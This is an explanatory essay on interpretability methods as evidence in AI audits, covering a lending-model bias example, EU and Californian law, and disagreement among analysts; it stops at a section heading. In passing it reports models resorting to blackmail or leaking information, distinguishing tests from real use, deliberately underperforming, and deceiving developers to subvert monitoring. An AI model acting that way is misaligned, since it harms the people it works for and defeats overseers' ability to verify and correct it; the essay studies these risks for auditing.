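# Interpretability as evidence in audits of AI systems

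## What an audit is and what interpretability tools measure

An audit is a systematic, independent check of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, on the basis of evidence. Audits have long been used in company accounting and hospitals. Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that explains a model's behaviour from its inputs, its internal activations or its weights. It is a newer field, and researchers still disagree about what its methods establish. Interpretability becomes relevant to an audit when an AI system's outputs do not settle whether it complies with a law, a technical standard or its developer's own safety commitments.

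Suppose a bank uses a language model as a lending assistant. The model receives a mortgage application with the applicant's name, income, credit score, county and loan details, and returns "approve" or "deny". The form has no field for ethnicity, but names give clues to it, and a customer group suspects that the assistant uses them. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers writing in their own names, tests almost the same case. The researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of invented applications. Each pair matched on everything relevant to credit, but one name was typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. Gemma 3, an openly released model from Google, approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with White names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names. That gap is well within chance, but the researchers'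 findings about the model's internals were less simple.

### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the reference vocabulary for audits. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which an auditor obtains objective evidence and evaluates it to determine how far the audited party fulfils the audit criteria. ISO wrote the guidelines for management systems, meaning an organisation's policies and processes, but allows other uses if the auditors have the necessary competence. Auditing a neural network is a fairly distant use, but the parts of the definition still apply.

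The audit criterion is the requirement the auditor judges the system against. It can come from a statute, an industry standard, a contract or the organisation's own policy. For the lending assistant, the criterion could be "applicants who are alike in credit terms get the same decision whatever their ethnicity" or "the assistant makes no use of ethnicity". Showing that the assistant meets the first may not establish that it meets the second, so the auditor has to know which one applies before choosing a test.

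ISO defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the audit criteria and can be verified. An interpretability result must meet both conditions to count as evidence. Anyone with a model's weights may be able to verify a picture of its internals by recomputing it, but the picture may still have no clear bearing on the criterion. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to produce findings, each of conformity or nonconformity, and then draws a conclusion from all the findings together.

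Audits differ in how independent the auditor is. An organisation conducts a first-party audit on itself, a customer or other interested party conducts a second-party audit, and an independent auditing body or public authority conducts a third-party audit. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend not to find internal audits of AI credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results.

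An audit also has a level of assurance, which is how confident the auditor is in the conclusion. Reviewers in other industries offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that develop the most capable models, distinguishes four levels. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system, largely trusts the company's statements, and can report finding no evidence of some dangerous ability. At the highest, checking is continuous and the conclusion should hold even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors. Nobody could yet carry out an audit at that level when the proposal was written. "We found no difference in approval rates across 1,500 matched pairs" belongs near the bottom of this scale if the bank chose the pairs and supplied the model, because the auditor then has only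 the bank's word that it uses the same model for its customers.

People loosely call several related activities audits. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for anything that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming one specific claim. Running the matched pairs is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when an independent party compares the result with a criterion and takes responsibility for a conclusion. In a red-team exercise, people attack the system to make it fail, for instance by searching for a wording of the bank's instructions that makes the assistant discriminate. A successful attack proves that a failure exists but provides little evidence of how often customers would encounter it. Brundage and colleagues list red-teaming among the methods an auditor may use. Certification is a formal statement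 by an authorised body that requirements are met, and it is normally based on an audit. ISO classes both certification audits and regulators' audits as third-party audits, and covers the rules for certifying management systems in a separate standard.

Verma and colleagues define auditability as a system's capacity to undergo independent evaluation, and hold that a system can be auditable without being explainable if its documentation, data records and logs are good enough. Interpretability is therefore one possible source of audit evidence among several, and it has to add something that the cheaper sources lack.

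### What the auditor can see

Which sources an auditor can use depends on their access to the model, including its activations and weights. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, 48 in the Gemma model above. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation. The weights are the numbers, fixed after training, that the model uses to compute each layer's activations from earlier ones.

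With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, which is enough to test the matched pairs. White-box access also lets the auditor read, and usually alter, the weights and activations. Grey-box access falls between the two. For example, an auditor might see some activations without having the weights. Definitions vary, and Brundage and colleagues count access to logits, the numerical scores behind each output token, as black-box access, though a stricter definition would exclude it.

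White-box access does not replace access to documents and staff, which covers training records, safety arguments, decision logs, incident reports and interviews. At the bank, an engineer might explain in five minutes that the software removes names from applications before passing them to the model. If the logs confirm this, the auditor can stop investigating names and turn to counties, which may also indicate ethnicity.

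Brundage and colleagues reserve comprehensive interpretability research for the third level of their scheme, which also includes full white-box access. In January 2026 they thought that level might become feasible in early 2027 if large investments began soon. At the second level, auditors make some use of model internals, for example to check whether a model deliberately underperforms on tests. How much access auditors should get is disputed, but access is hardly an obstacle for models with openly released weights, which is why so much of the evidence comes from them.

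### Tools that read a model

Interpretability findings can be correlational or causal. A correlational finding shows that something inside the model varies with, for example, an applicant's ethnicity. A causal finding shows that changing it while holding everything else fixed changes the output. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists confusing the two as the characteristic pitfall of probes, a popular tool, and recommends following a probe with an intervention. Black-box tests can also be causal. Swapping the name on an application, for instance, is a causal experiment on the whole system that requires no access to its internals.

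Feature attribution takes one input and the model's output for it, and scores how much each part of the input contributed to that output. Common methods such as LIME and SHAP vary the input many times and summarise how the output changes. For a denied applicant, the scores might give most weight to the credit score, some to the income and almost none to the name. This supports a claim about one decision, roughly "this denial rested mainly on the credit score". *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) classes these methods as correlational and approximate, and points to work showing that a developer can game SHAP so that it attributes decisions to harmless inputs when they depend on a sensitive attribute. An auditor who suspects the bank of bad faith therefore cannot rely on these scores alone.

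A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a model's activations. To build one for the lending assistant, the auditor runs a large set of applications through the model and stores one layer's activation at the last token of each, where the model is about to form its decision. The auditor then labels each activation with the group that the applicant's name suggests and trains the classifier to predict the label. The auditor has to test the probe on names that weren't in the training data, because with fifteen names per group, as in Tripathy and Buckmann's data, the classifier could memorize the names. Accurate predictions on new names support the claim that information about ethnicity is present in that layer and easy to extract, but they don't show whether the model uses it.

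It is also not always clear what a probe detects. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports probes for ethnic groups in several language models and lists the vocabulary items closest to each probe's direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction for "Asian" was close to words such as "Asian" and "Chinese", but the direction for "Black" was close to fragments of program code and unrelated words in several languages. An auditor could not tell from the second list that the probe was for ethnicity.

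Tripathy and Buckmann used a simpler measurement of the same kind. They subtracted the activation for each White name from the activation for its Black counterpart and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from about 0 at the first layer to about 1,200 at the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 at the last. At the two layers where they compared it with the full activation, the difference was only roughly 1 per cent as large. Still, the model carries a signal about the names through almost all of its layers and largely removes it just before the decision.

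A probe can find only the concept its builder had in mind, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require anyone to choose a concept in advance. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. For each activation, it produces a short list of active features, usually with labels that someone has written after looking at the texts that trigger them. An auditor would compare the features active on applications with White names and with Black names, and look for one whose label concerns ethnicity. This would show that a feature with that label is active on these applications, but the evidence is correlational until someone alters the feature and checks whether the decision changes.

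Tripathy and Buckmann made this comparison at four layers of Gemma 3, controlling for credit score, income and the other entries, and found no feature related to race. They had already measured a difference between the groups, so they suggest that the information may be spread across many features, or that the autoencoder, with about 16,000 features, may be too small to have one for it. Lan and colleagues describe a further problem, that a feature can seem to represent a concept but fail to activate in some of the cases where the concept occurs. Failing to find a feature for a concept with an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

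Activation oracles give the auditor answers in plain language instead of a list of features. An oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations and a written question, and to write an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the model under study on about a million examples. Some contain questions about hidden instructions that the model had received, some contain yes-or-no questions about a text, and in most the oracle must guess the words just before or after the point where the activations were taken. The auditor inserts the stored activations at placeholder positions in a prompt and adds a question, such as "Does the model take this applicant to be Black or White?"

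An oracle's answer is a lead to follow up. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly, do not signal low confidence and do not show the mechanism behind an answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Closed questions are easier to score but bias the oracle towards whichever option comes last, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) presents its two options in both orders and averages the results. A more serious problem for the bank is that an oracle may merely recover the input text from the activations, a worry that Karvonen and colleagues discuss. It could then reconstruct the applicant's name and make its own inference about ethnicity, even if the lending assistant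 never made one.

### Tools that change a model

Activation patching takes two inputs and one location inside the model. The auditor runs the application with the White name and stores the activation at some component, say one of the attention heads, which move information between tokens. Then the auditor runs the twin application with the Black name, overwrites the same component with the stored activation, and lets the model finish. Lan and colleagues write the effect of component *k* as

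$$\Delta_F(k) = F(\text{patched run}) - F(\text{unpatched run}),$$

where *F* is a chosen measure of the output. Here it could be the model's score for "approve" minus its score for "deny". Suppose the unpatched application scores −0.2 and the patched one +0.3. The effect is 0.5, and a denial has become an approval. This supports a causal claim about a place: what the component carried differed between the two names, and the difference moved this decision.

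Researchers who repeat the step over many components may arrive at a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to produce the behaviour. Besides a strong effect for every member, Lan and colleagues require that removing any single member make the circuit match the full model less well. They also warn that changing the second prompt, or measuring scores rather than probabilities, can change which components look important. In the lending case, the model treats the twins almost identically, so the method has little total difference to explain, though single components might still have effects that cancel one another.

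The information may also be spread across several layers. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) used patching to try to change the race of invented patients in short histories written by models. Patching a single layer was less effective for race than it had been for gender, and patching several neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that information about race is more spread out than information about gender.

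Steering needs only one run, during which the auditor adds a direction to the model's activations and watches the output. The direction usually comes from contrasting examples. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) uses pairs of sentences about a loan applicant that differ only in the words "Black" and "white". Tripathy and Buckmann instead used the average difference in activations between Black and White names, multiplied by up to 40. They took the 32 applications with White names that Gemma 3 had approved in a sample of 100 pairs and pushed the activations towards the Black average. At full strength in layers 18 to 24, this turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushing denied applications with Black names in the opposite direction produced few approvals.

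The signal that the SAE missed can therefore change decisions. Control directions, built from pairs of names within the same group, changed far fewer decisions, but they were also much shorter, which weakens the comparison. If the multipliers were the same, as the description suggests, the control intervention was weaker, and that alone could explain part of the difference.

The main steering test also pushes the model much harder than a change of name does. It adds 40 times a vector that is about 1 per cent of the activation, which makes the disturbance about 40 per cent of the activation. The test shows causally that decisions depend on the direction when someone forces it this strongly, and the matched pairs show, also causally, that an ordinary change of name leaves decisions almost unchanged. If the criterion is that equal applicants get equal decisions, the matched pairs test it directly,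 and Gemma 3 does well. Tripathy and Buckmann want a stricter criterion, which Gemma 3 fails, under which regulators could require vendors to demonstrate that injecting such a direction does not systematically alter outcomes.

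## What laws and standards ask developers to show

The auditor of the lending assistant must start with the text that sets the audit criterion. The main laws and standards require developers to keep records, run tests and inform other people. None of those discussed here requires developers to examine a model's activations or weights, although some readers think phrases in the EU's law, such as "correctly interpret" and "general logic", call for it.

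### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It distinguishes the provider of a system, who develops it and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. A bank that builds a lending assistant for its own use is both. These definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, have a separate set of duties.

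| Provision | What the provider must show or supply | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | A design and instructions that let the user interpret outputs | Deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system | Human overseers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Annex IV, points 2(b) and 2(e) | The system's general logic, and an assessment of the measures for interpreting outputs | Authorities and certifying bodies | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
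| Article 55 | Model evaluations, adversarial tests and risk mitigation | AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 92 | Access for an official evaluation, on request | AI Office | 2 August 2026 |

In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026, because standards and national authorities were late. The duties now apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as credit assessment, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, did not change the wording of any provision in the table. A system already in service before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The bank could therefore launch its assistant in November 2027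 without having to show an auditor anything under the high-risk articles, though replacing one language model with another would presumably count as a significant change and end the exemption.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. On a weak reading, a loan officer can interpret an AI system's denial if she knows what "deny" means, how often the system is wrong, and for which applicants it is least reliable. The bank can give her this information from behavioural tests. On a strong reading, she must also know what produced this particular denial, which she can't learn from error rates.

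Article 14 has the same ambiguity. It requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" the output. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper from the company Lexsi Labs, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out that the Act sets no threshold for how faithful an interpretation must be and no method for checking it. A heat map of the words that most influenced a decision would satisfy a permissive reading. They argue that it would not support a claim about the model's actual computation, because networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so the features overlap.

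Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation to include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs (amended text, quoted in Mahale, 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity*). Mahale takes the Act to require a description of how the system reaches its decisions, and calls mechanistic interpretability (the branch that explains a model by its internal components) the obvious source of such evidence. This reading goes further than the quoted words. A provider could describe the general logic by listing the architecture, the training data, the instructions given to the model and the rule that turns its scores into decisions. It could also honestly conclude, when assessing technical measures, that a confidence score is enough. The Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation of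 certain decisions, which raises separate problems.

Article 11 requires the documentation to demonstrate compliance and give national authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess it. Notified bodies are organisations that a public authority has designated to assess systems independently. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. According to the amending regulation, among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems can currently require a notified body. The bank therefore carries out its own conformity assessment of the lending assistant and keeps the documentation available to a supervisor, which may never request it.

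For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires evaluations with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. It also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. None of these requirements mentions a model's internals. But the state of the art changes, and if reading activations became a normal part of evaluation, the existing wording would cover it. Providers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance. According to the amending regulation, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity, so an auditor can't treat adherence to the code as conclusive proof of compliance.

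The Act comes closest to requiring a look inside the model in Article 92, which lets the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself. The current text, on the Commission's *Article 92* page, allows this if the provider's documents prove insufficient for judging compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The article doesn't name weights, but "other technical means" seems wide enough to include them. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.

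Article 75a, added by the 2026 amendment, gives the AI Office a related power over finished AI systems. The Office can order operators to give access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint outside auditors. Operators who disobey face fines. The power covers systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A bank's assistant built on Google's Gemma falls into neither category, so national authorities supervise it. They can obtain a high-risk system's source code only after tests and documents prove insufficient. In both regimes, officials start with paperwork and behaviour and turn to the system's internals when those fail. The new article doesn't define an explanation, so an engineer's account of the design documents might be enough.

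### California and Singapore

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, applies to developers of the most capable models. According to Seth and Sankarapu, it requires them to publish a transparency report on how they assessed catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. It does not require an independent auditor to approve a model before launch. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party safety determinations and a way to shut the model down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

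Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. Seth and Sankarapu are wrong to state that the law has no civil penalties. The penalties give a developer's commitments legal force, so auditors can use those commitments as criteria. If a developer commits in its framework to having researchers examine a model's internals before release, an auditor can check whether they did.

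SB 53 comes closest to addressing hidden properties in its list of reportable incidents. The list includes cases where a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers must report the cases they observe, but the law does not require them to prove that no such case will occur.

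Singapore's AI Verify is a voluntary testing framework, so its audience is whoever the company wants to convince. It combines governance principles with tests for them and a questionnaire about the company's processes. Seth and Sankarapu consider it the best match between claims and evidence in their survey, because it covers only properties that a tester can measure from outputs, such as bias on stated metrics and robustness against specified inputs. A third party with black-box access can repeat the tests. The toolkit does not directly measure deception or hidden objectives, so passing is not evidence about either. For the lending assistant, the matched pairs of applications would fit this framework well.

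### Four types of compliance claim

To meet these requirements, a developer may make claims about the process it followed, the system's measurable behaviour, the reason for a decision the system made, or the absence of a hidden property. Behavioural tests bear on each kind of claim differently.

Process claims, such as "We ran adversarial tests before release and recorded the results", are the most common, and much of Article 55 and SB 53 calls for them. Auditors check these claims with logs, dated records and interviews. Testing the model again may reveal that the original tests were poor, but neither retesting nor examining the model's activations can establish that anyone ran those tests before release.

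A claim about measurable behaviour might be that approval rates for matched applicants differ by less than one percentage point. Behavioural tests can settle this to a known precision if the test applications resemble real ones and the tested model is the one in use. Suppose an auditor runs 1,500 matched pairs and finds that 30 of them receive different decisions, split almost evenly between the two groups. The 95 per cent margin of error on the gap in approval rates is then about 0.7 points, which is just small enough to support the claim. Seth and Sankarapu agree that internal evidence is unnecessary here. They say the same of claims that a model has some capability, since one successful demonstration proves it.

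It is harder to decide whether behavioural tests can support a claim that a model lacks a capability. A failed attempt may mean that the model can't do the task, that the tester chose poor prompts, or that the model underperformed on purpose. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for "narrow capability bounds" but reject them for "bounded catastrophic capability". These claims differ in breadth and stakes, but both require the tester to infer from failed attempts that no attempt would succeed. Whether that inference is acceptable depends on how thorough the attempts were and how much harm a mistake would cause.

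Behavioural tests can settle some claims about the reason for a decision. If "the denial did not depend on the applicant's name" means that the assistant would have denied the same application under any other name, the auditor can change the name and check whether the decision changes. This method tests one suspected cause at a time, so it misses combinations that nobody thought to try, such as a name that matters only in certain counties. It also doesn't establish which rule the model applies, because two models can agree on every application in the test set and disagree on the next one. An auditor who adopts the strong reading of Article 13 or 14 therefore needs more evidence than outputs, but outputs may be enough under the weak reading.

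The remaining claims are that something is absent, for example that the model has no concealed objective or no secret instruction to favour certain applicants. Seth and Sankarapu argue that auditors cannot verify these claims from behaviour, because a model that hides the property during evaluation produces the same record as a model that never had it. They cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and in which models could distinguish tests from real use.

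The argument is valid if concealment is perfect, because a clean record is then equally likely with or without the hidden property and should not change the auditor's opinion. A model that conceals the property imperfectly will sometimes reveal it, so a long clean record is some evidence that the property is absent. But the auditor doesn't know how well a model with the property would conceal it, and can't learn this from the record. Behavioural tests can therefore disprove a claim of absence or lend it some support, but they can't prove it.

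Some developers could avoid the problem by making a weaker claim. A company might show that its safeguards would contain the model even if the model had a hidden objective, for instance because a second system checks every action before it takes effect. Researchers call this approach AI control. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control limits the risk only while the safeguards hold, and that statutes often require a claim about the model itself. They are right about the safeguards, but their survey is less reliable on what the statutes require.

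### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu define the "audit gap" by comparing two levels of access. For each legal or policy instrument, *A* is the level that its accepted evidence implicitly assumes, and *V* is the level that independent evaluators can routinely obtain. The five possible levels, in ascending order, are behavioural access, documents, grey-box access, white-box access and "state-embedded" access, where government bodies use legal authority to inspect. They based *V* on the access that four outside evaluators (the UK's AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) could usually get under voluntary agreements with developers in 2024 and 2025.

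An instrument is green if *V* is at least as high as *A*. It is amber if *V* is lower but a carefully controlled access arrangement could make up the difference, and red if evaluators do not yet use the necessary access at scale. Of the 21 instruments, 16 were amber and three were red. The red ones were a group of the AI Act's high-risk articles, SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. Singapore's framework was part green and part amber, and one United Nations resolution received no colour. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that no instrument has evidence requirements that evaluators can meet for all its claims.

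Their table does not follow this rule. Eight of the amber instruments, including Japan's guidelines for business, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, have *A* set at behavioural access, the lowest level on the scale. *V* cannot be lower than that, so all eight should be green. SB 53 and Article 55 have the same access codes (behavioural plus documents), but SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber. The United Arab Emirates' AI strategy is amber despite having no access code. It also counts as a post-2019 instrument, although the cited document dates from 2017.

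A smaller problem is that the appendix testing the coding's robustness counts four red rows where the table has three, apparently because it lists SB 1047 twice. Another is that Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. They missed SB 53's penalties even though it was one of the four.

In the worked example for SB 53, Seth and Sankarapu list the transparency report and the incident reports under "explicit requirement". Under "implicit technical assumption", they add that the developer must be able to establish, among other properties, the absence of precursors to a loss of control. They colour the row red because nobody can verify that absence from behaviour and documents. The colour therefore depends on what they think the law presupposes, while the definition of the gap refers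 to the evidence the law accepts. Applying that definition to the access codes as they stand removes most of the gap. What remains is mainly the AI Act's high-risk articles, the vetoed bill, and a few arrangements in which the state or the company itself does the inspecting.

Seth and Sankarapu maintain that recoding the disputed rows would not affect their conclusion, because evaluators still could not verify claims of absence. That is true, but it matters only if the instruments require such claims. They concede that many of the instruments may deliberately require an accountable process instead of a verified outcome, as regulators in other fields do when certainty is not possible. They answer that the legal texts still promise more than the process can deliver. Such a promise is hard to find in the wording of SB 53 or Article 55, which oblige developers to assess, mitigate and report.

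A developer can say little about the risk of losing control of a model without taking some view of what the model might conceal. If its transparency report states that the model has no hidden objectives, the developer has voluntarily made a claim of absence, and SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor of that report faces the problem that Seth and Sankarapu describe. They call such a claim "fragile", meaning that, even if it is true, an independent party can't reproduce the check or the evidence is the wrong kind to support the conclusion.

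One reply is that AI regulators could accept imperfect evidence, as regulators in other fields do. Aviation and medical-device authorities, for example, accept probabilistic bounds from tests combined with a structured argument for safety. Seth and Sankarapu answer that failures in those fields are better understood, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions a device will meet. They say they would substantially revise their position if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone, or if internal evidence proved no better than good behavioural tests at separating well-behaved models from deceptive ones.

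### The argument for interpretability in audits

The case for using interpretability in compliance audits needs more than a gap in the behavioural evidence. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Some audit criteria need claims that behaviour cannot settle.
2. Interpretability findings are reproducible and true to the model.
3. The tools find what is there, and a clean result carries weight.
4. Findings mean the same across languages and models.
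5. Auditors can get the necessary access and report soundly on what they find.

Therefore, interpretability can support compliance audits.

The legal texts support a limited form of premise 1. Most of their requirements concern process or measurable behaviour, which an auditor can check without interpretability. The exceptions are the AI Act's provisions on interpreting outputs, if read strongly, and the claims of absence that developers make in their own reports and commitments. Regulators and courts have had little occasion to choose between readings of the Act, because its high-risk articles do not yet apply.

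Premise 2 combines two conditions, that analysts agree on an explanation and that the explanation is correct, and one can hold without the other. Analysts might all reproduce the same explanation and be wrong about the model, or they might produce different explanations that are each partly right. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that both were partly correct but had used methods that made them impossible to compare. An auditor who had read only one of the first two papers would have had no reason to doubt it.

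The premises also differ in how much damage their failure would do. If premise 3 fails only for clean results, an auditor can still use a positive finding, particularly one that leads to a test of behaviour. For example, if a tool points to a secret instruction, the auditor can try to trigger it without relying on the tool. If premise 4 fails, the auditor must validate the tool again for each language and each model, which takes a lot of work but is possible. If premise 5 fails, the evidence stays inside the developer's own teams. Premise 2 is harder to do without, because a finding that depends on who does the analysis can't support a claim about the model, whoever has access.

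Seth and Sankarapu don't believe interpretability can close the gap yet. They propose a voluntary pilot and take seriously the objection that it might replace fragile behavioural assurance with internal evidence that is just as fragile but looks more scientific. If the pilot can't make the evidence reproducible, they would rather governments narrow the claims they ask developers to substantiate than adopt a weaker substitute.

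## Agreement between analysts on how a model works

Premise 2 fails if two competent analysts can examine the same model and reach incompatible conclusions about it. Suppose the bank's engineers conclude that the lending assistant makes its decisions in its early layers. An outside auditor, using the same weights and software, concludes that it makes them in its late layers. A supervisor who receives both reports can't tell whether anyone made a mistake, because both analyses may follow published practice.

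### Reproducibility, faithfulness and identifiability

An analysis is reproducible in the narrow sense if repeating it with the same data, code and settings gives the same numbers. Audits need a wider sense, in which a second analyst chooses their own settings, within the range that competent people would defend, and still reaches a compatible conclusion. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence.

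Analysts may agree on an explanation that isn't faithful to the model, and a model may have more than one faithful explanation. If two different circuits each give the same outputs as the full model, analysts can't use those outputs to identify either circuit as the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an explanation's fit to a model is well defined. Even if they are right, several explanations may fit equally well.

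Circuit researchers usually measure faithfulness by a proxy, which *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes as the degree to which a circuit replicates the full model's performance after the researcher disables the rest of the model. A circuit with a high score could still reach its answers by a mechanism that the intact model barely uses, so the score supports a weaker claim than the word "faithful" suggests.

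### Two explanations of one small network

The two conflicting papers that Lan and colleagues describe concern a very simple task. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied small networks that learn to combine permutations, or reorderings. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways. The network receives two of these permutations and must name the one that has the same effect as applying both in turn. This is an unusually easy case for interpretability because there are only 14,400 possible inputs, the mathematics of the task is fully understood, and the network has one hidden layer.

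Their explanation uses the fact that each permutation *a* has a matrix ρ(*a*), such that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. On this account the network looks up the matrices for its inputs *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer *c* by

$$\mathrm{tr}\left[\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right],$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest for the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. The evidence looked good. In one of the networks for five objects, the matrices accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variance in the weights that encode the inputs, and for 59 per cent of the variance in the output scores.

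Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of one-by-one matrices that record whether a permutation is even or odd. They concluded that the neurons sort permutations into cosets, which here are sets of permutations that share a property, such as moving item 1 to position 5. An idealised neuron adds one number for the left permutation to another for the right, and the two cancel exactly when the combined permutation has the property. Twenty-five such properties, one for each pair of item and position, are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

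They tested this account by damaging the networks. Reversing the sign of the numbers on one side reduced accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to zero. Reversing both sides changed nothing, as the account predicts, because the numbers still cancel. Most of the earlier evidence fit both explanations. For instance, the output scores correlate with the matrix formula, but Stander and colleagues proved that a network that only counts shared cosets would show the same correlation.

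*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then showed that each side had found a real property of the individual neurons. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, and the neurons' weights are projections of those vectors. A set of input weights has this structure exactly when it has both of the properties reported earlier. Neither earlier account fully explained how the neurons work together to produce the answer. The matrix account left the network's nonlinear step unexplained, and the coset account was compatible with many sets of weights, including some that would give wrong answers.

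The analysts differed mainly in which pattern they noticed and how much they thought it explained. All three papers studied the same task and architecture, so inconsistent methods, which Lan and colleagues blame for the conflict, can't be the whole explanation.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the damage tests on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. Passing the tests was therefore only weak support for the coset account, though failing them could have refuted it. As a stricter check, they turned each explanation into a program that uses the network's weights to compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy, faster than trying every input. A wrong explanation makes the guarantee weaker but never false, so nobody has to trust the analyst. Across 100 networks, the coset account never guaranteed more than 0 per cent accuracy. Their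 own account guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks and took about a third as long as an exhaustive check.

The new account also guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only the other half. They add that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves further choices. This partial reconciliation came 20 months after the first paper. An auditor with only a few weeks to study a full-sized language model would be in a much worse position.

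### Why several explanations can fit one model

More careful work might have prevented that dispute, but it would not prevent every disagreement. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria guarantee a unique explanation of a given behaviour. They trained very small networks on logical functions so that they could list and check every candidate explanation.

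The function "exclusive or" returns true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two methods give the same outputs on all four possible inputs but have different intermediate steps, so an analyst has to look inside the network to tell which one it uses.

To explain how a model produces a behaviour, analysts can find a circuit that reproduces it and work out what the circuit computes, or they can propose an algorithm and search the network for parts that correspond to its steps. The algorithm counts as a match if changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding step. Méloux and colleagues found that neither approach yields a unique explanation. A single network contained several circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error, a single circuit allowed several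 interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network step by step. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with the size of the network.

An audit criterion rarely depends on the whole explanation of a model, so non-identifiability harms an audit only when the explanations that fit the model differ on the point being audited. If every explanation that fits the lending assistant implies that it ignores the applicant's name, the auditor doesn't need to know which one is correct. A defender of interpretability can also argue that the criteria for explanations are too loose, and that a requirement such as simplicity would remove most of the candidates. For auditing, this is a weaker answer, because analysts would have to agree on a measure of simplicity, and a trained network may not be simple.

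### How the test affects the result

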